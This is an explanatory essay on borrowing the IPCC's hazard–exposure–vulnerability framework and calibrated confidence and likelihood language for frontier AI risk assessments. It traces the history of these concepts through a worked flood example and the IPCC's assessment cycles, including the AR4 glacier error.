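# Using IPCC Risk Concepts and Uncertainty Language to Assess Frontier AI Risk

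## What IPCC assessments and frontier AI risk assessments do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. Over almost four decades, it has developed conventions for describing risks and stating how certain it is of its findings. Assessors of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a comparable job. Companies, government institutes and international panels publish judgements about the harm that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, could do. Ministers, regulators and customers may act on those judgements. But AI assessors have no shared vocabulary like the IPCC's, and it is an open question whether borrowing the IPCC's would make their work clearer.

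### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Representatives of its 195 member governments meet in plenary sessions and make decisions by consensus. IPCC authors assess published research rather than doing new research for the IPCC. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Authors may set out what different choices would imply, but they do not tell governments which to make.

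The IPCC's authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation (ways of limiting climate change). Each group writes a report in every assessment cycle, and a synthesis report then combines them. People refer to the cycles by number, so AR4 is the fourth assessment report (2007), AR5 the fifth (2013–14) and AR6 the sixth (2021–23). AR6 took almost seven and a half years, from an opening session in October 2015 to a synthesis report in March 2023, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current cycle.

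An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chooses among them, seeking a range of disciplines and regions and a mix of new and experienced authors. The authors volunteer their time. By the IPCC's count, 234 authors assessed about 14,000 publications for Working Group I's part of AR6. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed work, but the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* also allows them to use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. This matters for comparisons with AI, where companies hold much of the evidence.

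Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers once the report is complete. Each chapter has two or more review editors, who check that the authors have not avoided anything awkward. The authors also use defined terms to show how certain they are of their findings.

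The Summary for Policymakers is a short account of the main findings for governments, which must approve it line by line. Delegates go through the text in a plenary session, with the authors present, until the participating countries agree. According to the IPCC's factsheet on approval (2024), this makes the statements as direct and unambiguous as possible, and the authors' presence keeps every change consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters themselves as a comprehensive and balanced account without debating each line.

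Governments also influence the process much earlier, when they agree the outline. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly account of the procedure, reports that some have opposed references to "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main drivers of climate change. An IPCC summary is therefore both a scientific and a negotiated text. Fixed definitions probably help, because a delegate who wants a softer word has to argue that the evidence fits that word's definition.

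### Who assesses frontier AI

No single body does for AI what the IPCC does for the climate. Developers are the first to assess new models because they have access before anyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do this under a safety framework, a written company policy on which dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Their main tool is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Each company publishes its conclusions, usually when it releases the model. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

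Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run their own tests. So do independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group that also reviews what developers write about their models. Both groups depend heavily on developers for access. Like the developers, they spend much of their effort on particular models, often under a release deadline, whereas the IPCC assesses a body of literature over several years.

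Two international projects come closer to the IPCC's kind of work. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the UK's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations oversaw the work. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Like IPCC assessments, the report synthesises existing research and points out where experts disagree.

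The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no plenary in which delegates go through a summary line by line, because its findings, according to the United Nations, are not subject to UN review or approval.

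Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution, which did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure and working methods. The resolution also left many other matters for later, including how panel members should word statements about risk.

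### One sentence and its possible meanings

Suppose one of these assessors wrote, "This model poses a low risk of aiding a cyberattack." A reader could interpret this in at least four ways. Testers may have found that the model was too weak to produce a working attack. The model may be capable but have few targets within reach, because the systems worth attacking are not connected to the internet. There may be many targets, but with defences good enough that most attacks would fail or do little damage. Or the testers may have had only four days and a handful of tasks, seen nothing alarming, and written "low" for lack of a better answer.

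It matters which of these the writer meant. If the model is weak, the judgement may not hold for the next release, and assessors should test again. If the targets are out of reach, assessors should watch what the targets' owners connect to the internet. If defences are preventing the harm, a hospital that runs old, unpatched software should not be reassured. If the evidence is thin, nobody has learned much about the risk, and the sensible next step is more testing. The writer may also have meant that the model could do great harm and that only the developer's own safeguards, such as trained refusals and account monitoring, prevent it. In that case the risk changes as soon as someone bypasses them.

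The word "low" is also ambiguous. One reader may take it to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance over the next year and another a one-in-ten chance, and neither would notice the hundredfold difference in conversation. A third may think it describes the size of the damage rather than its probability.

Three IPCC conventions address parts of this, at least in principle. The first separates hazard (what could cause harm) from exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). AR6 added the response to the risk, so a writer who follows this convention has to state which of these is low. The second is calibrated language, in which confidence rates how well supported a finding is and likelihood gives a range of probability; "likely", for instance, means 66–100%. The third is the burning embers diagram, which uses colour-graded bars to show how the level of risk rises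 with global warming. An AI version would need to replace temperature with another measure, perhaps model capability. These conventions would not give the assessor with four days of tests any more evidence, but they would make it harder to use an adjective to hide how short the testing was.

### The "IPCC for AI"

Proposals to copy the IPCC for AI predate the current generation of AI models. In June 2018, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would share research and produce assessments at its members' request, to guide "responsible adoption" of AI. Its backers presented it as "an IPCC of AI". Chivot's *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* argued that such a panel would only hinder international cooperation on AI. The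 plan led to the Global Partnership on AI, whose 15 founding members included the United States, India and the European Union (Science|Business, *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*).

The comparison returned in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, this time with a focus on safety. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), by the DeepMind co-founder and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for an expert-led body that would gather evidence and leave primary research and policy to others. Eight days later, the two men and five co-signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published design principles for it in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They asked for global membership, stable funding, distance from politics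 and protection for companies' intellectual property. The seven principles include one on benchmarks but do not cover the wording of findings, although Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped in the earlier article that such a body would shape "protocols and norms about reporting on AI".

The usual reason for the analogy, given in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), is that experience with climate change suggests countries need a shared understanding of the facts before they can act together. Later authors disagreed mostly about how much of the IPCC's design to keep. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes that a council of 40 states approve an annual report, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, with dissenting governments free to add footnotes. It drops the IPCC's consensus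 requirement because AI changes too quickly for it. It also suggests that one working group agree on a definition of risk, and that the report include every credible position on an issue to show the underlying uncertainty. These two suggestions are about as close as any of the proposals comes to reporting conventions.

Frontier AI risk assessments can adopt the IPCC's conventions without copying the institution. An AI panel that worked at the IPCC's recent pace would be describing models that hardly anyone still used. Governments have still not agreed when the working group reports of the IPCC's seventh cycle, which began in July 2023, should appear. They disagree over whether all three must be ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. According to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline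 continues*, many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want longer, partly because they say reviewers need the time. An October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement. On 4 December governments passed a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

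A company, by contrast, could put a confidence rating on its next risk assessment without asking any government, but the rating might not mean as much as the IPCC's, because the conventions may depend on the institution more than they appear to. IPCC authors base confidence partly on how far the evidence agrees, which presupposes a literature from many independent teams. A developer that has run one unpublished set of tests has no such literature to consult. When IPCC authors write "high confidence", outside reviewers have also had two chances to object and can read the replies, whereas a reader of a company's report often has only the company's word.

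### Evidence for and against borrowing

Different questions require different kinds of evidence. The IPCC's written guidance shows how authors are supposed to use a term, and interviews with authors show how they use it under deadline, which may differ. Conceptual analysis needs no data, since a careful reading of the definitions can reveal that two scales measure the same thing. Experiments with readers can test whether the public takes "likely" to mean 66–100%, but an experiment that uses sentences about the climate leaves some doubt about how people would read the same words about AI.

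AI risk frameworks that already use hazard, exposure and vulnerability can show that this division is workable, but not that it has improved anyone's judgement. Published AI risk assessments show how assessors currently word risk. Expert surveys and the records of past forecasts help answer a harder question, which is whether anyone can estimate probabilities about AI well enough to justify the precision of a likelihood term. Applying the IPCC conventions to a single risk, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, can show where they work and where they don't, but not that a minister would make better decisions with the result. The reader experiments come closest to showing that, but they test only understanding, which is one part of deciding well.

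## How the IPCC came to separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The IPCC took the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability from people who studied earthquakes, cyclones and floods. Until 2012 it mainly used "vulnerability", and applied that word to much of what it now calls risk.

### Risk as a product

In July 1979, the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought seismologists, engineers and planners to Geneva for a four-day meeting whose agenda included terminology. UNDRO's earlier studies had used "vulnerability" to mean disaster risk as a whole, while E. M. Fournier d'Albe of UNESCO used it to mean the share of a thing's value that a given earthquake would probably destroy.

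The experts settled on something close to Fournier d'Albe's usage. In their report, the UN's *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (1980), a natural hazard is the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon will occur in a given area and period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss from an event of a given size, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The "elements at risk" are the people, buildings, services and economic activities in the area. Risk is the expected loss, which comes from multiplying the terms:

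risk = hazard × vulnerability × elements at risk

UNDRO wanted a method simple enough for planners in developing countries, who had to decide where to put new settlements and how strongly to build them. But an annex to the report shows that the simple product holds only for events of one size. A stronger earthquake destroys a larger share of the same building, so vulnerability is a curve and not a single number. If d(x) is the share lost in an event of magnitude x, and p(x) is the probability density of that magnitude over the period, then:

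risk = elements at risk × ∫ d(x) p(x) dx

The annex also outlines a fuller version, in which building strength varies at random too. It does not adopt this version because the data were too poor, and recommends replacing the curve with a few steps and adding up the results.

Other disaster researchers thought this approach left out most of what made people vulnerable. Two families in identical houses can suffer very differently from the same flood if only one has savings, insurance and a car. *Climate Change* (Lavell, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2012), the opening chapter of an IPCC special report, dates this line of work to the 1970s. Its proponents objected to "physicalist" accounts, which explained losses by the force of the event alone. They defined vulnerability as the characteristics of people and their circumstances that affect how well they can anticipate, cope with, resist and recover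 from an event, which makes it harder to express on a scale from 0 to 1.

### AR4 puts exposure inside vulnerability

Climate researchers had meanwhile developed a definition of their own. In AR4, the IPCC (2007) described vulnerability as the degree to which a system is susceptible to the adverse effects of climate change and unable to cope with them. Vulnerability depended on the "character, magnitude, and rate" of the climate change that reaches the system, the system's sensitivity (how strongly it reacts to a given change), and its adaptive capacity (its ability to adjust). The wording had barely changed since the third assessment report in 2001. Sharma (2019) found only that "susceptible to, or unable to cope with" had become "and unable to cope with", so that sensitivity and a lack of adaptability counted together.

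In this scheme, "exposure" meant the climate change that reached the houses on a flood plain, not the houses themselves. *Has the IPCC's revised vulnerability concept been well adopted?* (Estoque, Ishtiaque and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers measured it by the length of heatwaves, the intensity of droughts or the number of floods. Vulnerability therefore included what disaster researchers called the hazard. A town could become more vulnerable because it rained harder upstream, even though nothing in the town had changed, and readers could not tell from a high score whether the climate was harsh or the people were poor.

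AR4's chapter on key vulnerabilities (IPCC, 2007) also allowed the word "vulnerability" to refer to the vulnerable system, such as a low-lying island, to the impact, such as the flooding of coastal cities, or to the mechanism behind the impact, such as the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. A reader who saw "a key vulnerability" in a summary would have needed the surrounding text to know which of these it meant.

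### SREX and the propeller

The change came with a report on extreme events. The IPCC and the UN's disaster reduction office agreed, with support from the Norwegian government, on a joint effort to bring climate scientists and disaster specialists together. The result was *Managing the Risks of Extreme Events and Disasters to Advance Climate Change Adaptation* (2012), usually called SREX. Lavell and colleagues set out its terms:

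- Hazard is the "potential occurrence of a natural or human-induced physical event" that may cause death, injury, damage or loss.
- Exposure is the presence of people, livelihoods, infrastructure or other assets "in places that could be adversely affected".
- Vulnerability is "the propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected".

They explained why they had departed from AR4's definition, which made physical causes part of vulnerability. They wanted to stress the social context and treat vulnerability as "independent of physical events". This helped to explain why extreme weather and disasters often fail to coincide in disaster databases. DesInventar, a database that began in Latin America, had recorded tens of thousands of small and medium-sized disasters in 29 countries over 30 years. Many such disasters follow weather that is not statistically extreme, because many people live in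 its path and few of them can absorb the loss.

Lavell and colleagues did not fully separate hazard from exposure and vulnerability. They wrote that a physical event becomes a hazard only where people or assets are exposed and in a condition to be harmed. On that reading, a cyclone over an empty ocean is not a hazard, and nobody can identify a hazard without first knowing something about exposure and vulnerability. They also defined "disaster risk" as the likelihood of a severe disruption over a specified period, whereas UNDRO had defined risk as the expected amount of loss.

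AR5 brought the new terms into the main assessments in 2014. Working Group II drew hazard, exposure and vulnerability as three blades meeting at risk in the middle, a shape the IPCC later called a propeller. The new terms changed what researchers were supposed to measure. weADAPT's *Applying the IPCC 2014 framework for hazard-specific vulnerability assessment under climate change* explains that assessors following AR4 chose indicators of exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity, but those following AR5 need only sensitivity and adaptive capacity to assess vulnerability. Flood records and rainfall projections now belong under hazard.

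### One flood in two towns

A small calculation shows why the separation is useful. Imagine two towns, Aldford and Brayford, on the same river, each with a 1% chance of the same flood every year. Aldford has 1,000 houses on its flood plain, worth $200,000 each, and the flood would destroy 30% of their value. In UNDRO's terms, the hazard is 0.01, the elements at risk are worth $200 million and the vulnerability is 0.3. The flood would cost $60 million, so at a 1% chance per year the expected loss is $600,000 a year.

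Suppose that Brayford differs from Aldford only in exposure. It has 200 houses on the flood plain, built no better than Aldford's, so the flood would cost it $12 million and the expected loss is $120,000 a year. Suppose instead that Brayford has as many houses on the flood plain as Aldford, but with raised floors and wiring, so that the flood would destroy only 6% of their value. The cost and the expected loss would be the same as in the first case. Someone who saw only the expected loss could not tell the two cases apart. In the first case the town should be careful about where it allows new houses, and in the second it should keep up its building standards.

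| Situation | Yearly chance of flood (hazard) | Property on flood plain (exposure) | Share lost (vulnerability) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldford today | 1% | $200m | 30% | $600,000 |
| Brayford with fewer houses | 1% | $40m | 30% | $120,000 |
| Brayford with sturdier houses | 1% | $200m | 6% | $120,000 |
| Aldford with an upstream reservoir | 0.5% | $200m | 30% | $300,000 |
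| Aldford after moving half its houses | 1% | $100m | 30% | $300,000 |
| Aldford after flood-proofing | 1% | $200m | 15% | $300,000 |
| Aldford with a reservoir and 1,500 new houses | 0.5% | $500m | 30% | $750,000 |

Aldford can halve its expected loss by acting on any one of the terms. An upstream reservoir reduces the hazard by making the flood rarer. Buying out half of the houses and moving their owners uphill reduces exposure. Flood doors, raised sockets and a good warning system reduce vulnerability. If a worsening climate doubled the chance of the flood to 2%, Aldford could still cut its expected loss to $300,000 by buying out half of the houses and flood-proofing the rest.

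The product works well for one size of flood, but not once the river can produce more than one. Suppose Aldford also faces a deeper flood, with a yearly chance of 0.2%, that destroys 60% of the value of any house it reaches, with or without flood doors. The town's expected annual loss is then $540,000 if it flood-proofs its houses and $420,000 if it moves half of them. The two measures looked equally good before, but they now differ because flood-proofing reduces vulnerability only up to a certain depth of water. *Determinants of risk*, the Stockholm Environment Institute's summary of another SREX chapter, reports a similar pattern with high confidence. Intensity and exposure tend to explain more of the loss than vulnerability does in rare and violent events, while vulnerability matters increasingly in smaller and more frequent ones.

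The bottom row of the table shows a different problem, in which reducing the hazard led to more exposure. The reservoir halved the chance of the flood, the council concluded that the flood plain was now safe, and builders put up another 1,500 houses there. The expected loss rose to $750,000, which is more than it was before the reservoir. An engineer who changed only the hazard term would have reported that the risk had fallen by half.

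### Why the IPCC speaks of interactions

This is roughly why the IPCC did not give a formula for risk. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, the guidance for AR6, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) define risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems". Risks from the impacts of climate change, they write, result from "dynamic interactions" between hazards, exposure and vulnerability. Each of these is uncertain and can change over time, either on its own or because people decide to change it. They warn that even whether a risk rises or falls may depend on social and economic developments. An author who assumes that one of the three stays constant therefore has to state that assumption.

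Multiplication also requires numbers in compatible units, which often don't exist. The IPCC's definition covers cultural, aesthetic and spiritual losses as well as economic ones, and people value these differently. Reisinger and colleagues don't require authors to quantify a risk, but they do require anyone who calls a risk "high" to explain what that means, for instance that at least a stated number of people would face unusual seasonal water shortages. Where no such number is possible, the author should explain how they reached the judgement.

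The formula is still in use. PreventionWeb's *Vulnerability*, on a United Nations website about disaster risk, gives risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. A framework for rapid assessments from the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) attributes the same equation to AR6. The equation is popular for a good reason, since it correctly implies that there is no risk if any term is zero, as when a flood reaches nobody. It may also be accurate enough for one event, one kind of loss and a short period. It causes problems when people use it to compare measures that affect several terms at once, as the reservoir did.

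Much of the guidance is about wording. Authors should not write that climate change "increases flood risk" if they have assessed only how often rivers flood, because better river management has reduced flood risk in many places. They should avoid "potential risks" because the word "risk" already implies potential. A consequence that is certain, such as the extra electricity used by more air conditioning, is a trade-off, not a risk. Working Group I adopted a neutral term, "climatic impact driver", for changes in the climate that may hurt some people and help others, so that its authors did not have to call them hazards before anyone had assessed the effects. The guidance is advice from members of the Working Groups, not an approved IPCC text.

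### Response, and risks that affect one another

The guidance also made a larger change by extending "risk" to human responses to climate change, which may fail to achieve their purpose or may do harm elsewhere. For example, planting bioenergy crops to replace fossil fuels can raise food prices. Earlier reports had mostly reserved "risk" for the effects of climate change, at least in their headline findings. Reisinger and colleagues treated risks from responses separately and said that hazard, exposure and vulnerability generally do not apply to them, because the climate may play no direct part.

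*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) made response a fourth determinant of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The paper shares six authors with the earlier document and is best read as an extension of it. Since 2001 the IPCC had counted the capacity to respond as part of vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues wanted to distinguish that capacity from what people do, including doing nothing or taking actions in another sector that nobody linked to the risk. In Aldford, the money to build a reservoir is part of the town's capacity, and building it is a response.

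AR6 took a middle course, keeping three determinants but drawing responses as "wings" on the propeller's blades. According to the figure's caption, these responses modify hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The practical difference is small, because under either scheme an assessor has to ask what people are doing about a risk and whether their response makes anything worse.

Reisinger and colleagues use "risk" only for bad outcomes and recommend "opportunity" or "benefit" for good ones, but Simpson and colleagues use "risk" for both, arguing that decision makers weigh them together. The narrower meaning is better for an assessor who wants readers to understand "low risk" without a glossary, because it is closer to everyday speech.

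Simpson and colleagues also noticed that IPCC authors had run out of agreed words for complicated risks. The glossaries of recent special reports defined only "compound" and "emergent" risk, yet the reports used at least a dozen other terms, mostly as individual authors saw fit. They proposed three kinds of connection:

- Compounding means that causes or risks act on each other, as when heat and drought together do more damage than either would alone.
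- Cascading means that one risk sets off others. Drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and the burnt slopes later give way in landslides.
- Aggregating means that independent things happen to coincide, such as a wildfire and an earthquake.

They sorted assessments into three kinds by how much interaction each includes. The simplest covers one cause for each determinant. The second also covers how several causes interact, and the most demanding adds how one risk affects another.

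The European heatwave of 2018 shows what the simplest kind of risk assessment can miss. For railways, such an assessment would combine the extreme heat, the temperature the rails can tolerate, the time they spent in the heat, and the limits that low rivers placed on shipping as an alternative. It would leave out the wildfires in Attica, Greece, which killed more than 100 people. Strong winds, drought and heat combined to cause the fires. An early spring had produced more vegetation, which dried out the soil faster than usual, and poor planning and badly coordinated evacuation contributed to the deaths.

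During Cape Town's drought of 2015–2018, a response to the water shortage created a risk of its own. Officials were slow to act, partly because declaring a disaster was politically dangerous, and by early 2018 the city of four million people was preparing for "day zero", when the taps might run dry. Wealthier residents invested in private water supplies. This made sense for each household, but it threatened the city's income from water bills when the city also risked losing tourists and needed money for desalination and groundwater projects. No planning scenario before the drought had considered this combination. In AR6, the IPCC's *Increasingly complex climate-related risks* adapted the scheme and called this complexity central to the assessment.

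The drawback is that an assessor who follows every connection will never finish, because almost any risk affects some other risk. Simpson and colleagues advise choosing a level of complexity at the start, often a low one, and revising the assessment as knowledge improves.

### Objections and replies

The IPCC's definitions are still ambiguous. *Unpacking the Semantics of Risk in Climate Change Discourses* (Adamo, Sperotto and colleagues, 2024) compares the AR6 wording with a formal ontology, which is an explicit model of the kinds of thing that exist in a field and how they relate. In this analysis, hazards are events that have not happened yet, but it is unclear whether the IPCC means particular future events or types of event. "Impact" can mean any change in the world or only a change that helps or hinders somebody's goals. Under the narrower meaning, more snow may be an impact for a farmer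 whose crops it destroys and for a ski resort that benefits, but not for a fish farm it doesn't affect.

Adamo and colleagues' most useful example is a river's tendency to burst its banks. This is a predisposition that leads to damage, but the river itself isn't harmed, whereas the IPCC's wording suggests that vulnerability belongs to whatever may suffer harm. They therefore let vulnerability belong either to the thing at risk or to something that enables the loss. This makes the definition more complete but arguably less useful, because it again blurs the line that SREX had drawn between hazard and vulnerability. Anyone who has to decide whether an AI model's weak safeguards are part of the hazard or a vulnerability will face the same difficulty.

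Even experienced authors use the terms loosely. In the railway example, Simpson and colleagues count the time the rails spent in the heat as exposure. Under SREX's definition, exposure is the presence of the rails, and the duration of the heat looks more like a property of the hazard.

Adamo and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC needs definitions that many disciplines and the general public can use. Reisinger and colleagues allow some flexibility in borderline cases. If people fall ill after migrating because of climate change, for example, IPCC authors may attribute the risk to the climate or to the response, or leave the question open, provided that they explain what drives the harm. This is reasonable in prose, where a reader can follow the explanation, but less so in a database or an index, where two teams have to classify the same fact in the same way. It is not yet clear that Adamo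 and colleagues' own definitions would solve this problem. They had not yet tested them with climate researchers, and they define a hazard as an event "likely to cause" a loss, although the IPCC gives "likely" its own meaning.

Many researchers did not adopt the change. Estoque and colleagues searched for articles from 2017 to 2020 with "climate" and "vulnerability" in the title and found 464 that used a clear concept of vulnerability. Of these, 201 (43%) used the concept from the third and fourth assessments, 241 (52%) used some other concept, and only 16 (3%) used the one from SREX and AR5. The remaining six used a similar concept without citing either report. Some researchers kept the old concept so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, or because their field's standard indices were based on it. Others attributed AR4's definition to AR5.

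The count probably understates the influence of the new terms. A study that follows SREX may well have "risk" rather than "vulnerability" in its title, and Estoque and colleagues concede that their search would have missed it. Many of the 16 studies were assessing vulnerability as part of a risk. But Estoque and colleagues also blame the IPCC for never explaining how to apply the new concept or whether it had abandoned the old one. AR6 did not settle the matter. Anyone who wants assessors to adopt a vocabulary would do well to publish worked examples with it.

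There is also a political objection to stressing vulnerability. If Brayford floods more often because of emissions from elsewhere, a long account of its old wiring and slow sirens may leave readers thinking about what the town failed to fix and not about the people who made the flood more likely. Disaster researchers had stressed vulnerability for the opposite reason, to show that poverty and bad government turn ordinary weather into disasters. The emphasis suits earthquakes, which nobody causes, better than it suits climate change.

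The IPCC responds partly by explaining what causes vulnerability. The causes that Adamo and colleagues quote from AR6 include marginalisation, governance and historical inequity such as colonialism, most of which are not the fault of the people who suffer. Separating hazard from vulnerability also helps. AR4's definition included the changing climate in a town's vulnerability, so a single score could hide how much of the problem came from outside the town. With hazard as its own term, Simpson and colleagues can report that greenhouse gas emissions made the weather behind Cape Town's drought three times more likely, and then discuss the city's slow response separately.

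## The rules for stating confidence and likelihood

Separating hazard from exposure and vulnerability shows readers what a risk consists of, but not how much to trust the people describing it. The IPCC wrote rules for communicating this in 2000 and revised them in 2005 and 2010, each time in response to how authors had used or ignored the previous version.

### Confidence as a probability

The first two assessments had no common rules. In 1990, Working Group I grouped its main findings under headings that showed roughly how certain it was. In the second assessment, most Working Group II chapters gave levels of confidence without numbers, as Mastrandrea and Mach recount in *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports* (2011). According to the IPCC's *Working Group II* report of 2001, authors could not agree on a single set of terms because their subjects and methods varied so much.

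Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. They treated confidence as a probability in the Bayesian sense, which means a measure of how strongly people believe something given the evidence they have seen. A team of authors would look at the observations, models and theory, decide how strongly it believed a conclusion, and choose one of five levels. Each level had a band of probabilities attached, so that two people who wrote "high confidence" would mean the same thing. The bands changed in 2005, and the IPCC dropped the numbers in 2010:

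| Confidence level | 2000 guidance | 2005 guidance | 2010 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | At least 9 out of 10 | No number |
| High | 67–95% | About 8 out of 10 | No number |
| Medium | 33–67% | About 5 out of 10 | No number |
| Low | 5–33% | About 2 out of 10 | No number |
| Very low | 5% or less | Less than 1 out of 10 | No number |

Moss and Schneider also drew a grid, with the amount of evidence along one side and the level of agreement among experts along the other. It has four corners, which the IPCC's *Approach of the Assessment* describes:

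- "Well-established" findings have plenty of evidence and agreement, for instance because several lines of evidence support them.
- "Established but incomplete" findings have agreement but less evidence, perhaps only one or two lines of it.
- "Competing explanations" arise where there is plenty of evidence but different models account for different parts of it.
- "Speculative" ideas are plausible, but the literature barely covers them.

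The grid shows why a team's confidence is limited, which the confidence level alone does not. A team may have only medium confidence because hardly anyone has studied the question, or because many people have studied it and disagree. More data would probably help in the first case, while in the second somebody has to work out why the studies conflict.

The working groups did not all follow the guidance. Working Group II adopted the confidence levels, and Working Group III used no calibrated language. Working Group I, which had more statistics and model results, created a separate likelihood scale for them. Its ranges did not overlap, with "likely" meaning 66–90% and "very likely" 90–99%. The synthesis report then had to combine findings that used different scales or none.

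### Odds of being correct

The IPCC tried to accommodate everyone in the next version, a four-page note for AR4 that offered three scales (IPCC, 2005). The first described evidence and agreement in words. The second gave confidence as the odds that a model, analysis or statement was correct. The third was Working Group I's likelihood scale, which now joined the common rules and gave the probability of "some well defined outcome" in the past or future.

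The new confidence levels were mostly single values, not bands. This avoided sharp boundaries but left gaps between the levels, so a team that put its belief at 65% had to decide whether that was closer to "about 5 out of 10" or "about 8 out of 10". "Very high" confidence also became easier to reach, so a belief of 92%, which had counted as high confidence in 2000, now counted as very high.

The likelihood terms no longer had upper limits. "Likely" now meant any probability above 66%, and "very likely" any above 90%. This suits an author who can show that a probability is above 66% but can't show that it is below 90%.

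The note also advises authors not to make a statement trivial just to raise their confidence in it. They should not choose the middle of the evidence or agreement scale because it feels safe, or write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. That last mistake would be easy to make with AI. For example, never having tested whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is not a reason to put the chance at around 50%.

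In AR4, Working Group I mostly used likelihood and Working Group II mostly used confidence. Working Group III used only the terms for evidence and agreement, because it thought subjects involving human choices were hard to quantify. These differences were reasonable, since an author can turn the spread of results from a set of climate models into a probability but usually can't derive one from the literature on carbon taxes.

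The 2005 note did not explain how confidence and likelihood fitted together, although both now had probabilities attached. Mastrandrea and Mach found an example in Working Group II's summary, where one sentence used "likely" for the conclusion that human-caused warming had had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems, and another used "high confidence" for nearly the same conclusion. The IPCC's tables defined "likely" as a probability above 66% and "high confidence" as about 80%, and readers could not tell whether the two sentences were meant to differ. Scholars still dispute whether the two scales measure different things.

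### Glaciers, harvests and an outside review

The most famous mistake in AR4 concerned the Himalayan glaciers. Working Group II's report stated that the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, stating that their area would "likely" shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The source was a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF, not a peer-reviewed study.

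The published review comments show how this got through review. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an outside review of the IPCC, reports that six experts read the section in the first draft and none criticised it. One reviewer of the second draft noticed the contradiction ("100,000? You just said it will disappear"). The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer cited research suggesting that large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of it. India's government objected to the claim in the draft summary and asked for a reference. The authors shortened that part of the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

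The error became public soon after critics seized on published emails between climate scientists as evidence of collusion. Both affairs damaged the IPCC's credibility, according to TWAS, the academy of sciences for the developing world. In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University.

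The glacier error was mainly a failure to check a source and answer reviewers, so better uncertainty language would not have corrected it. An honest rating of the evidence might have exposed it, though, since "limited evidence" would have looked odd beside a "very high" likelihood. The committee found the same weakness elsewhere in Working Group II's summary, where authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence. One was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". Another was that adapting low-lying coasts to sea-level rise would cost 5–10% of GDP or more. Each relied on a few unpublished studies. By the IPCC's own guidance, authors should normally have used the confidence scale only where there was high agreement and much evidence.

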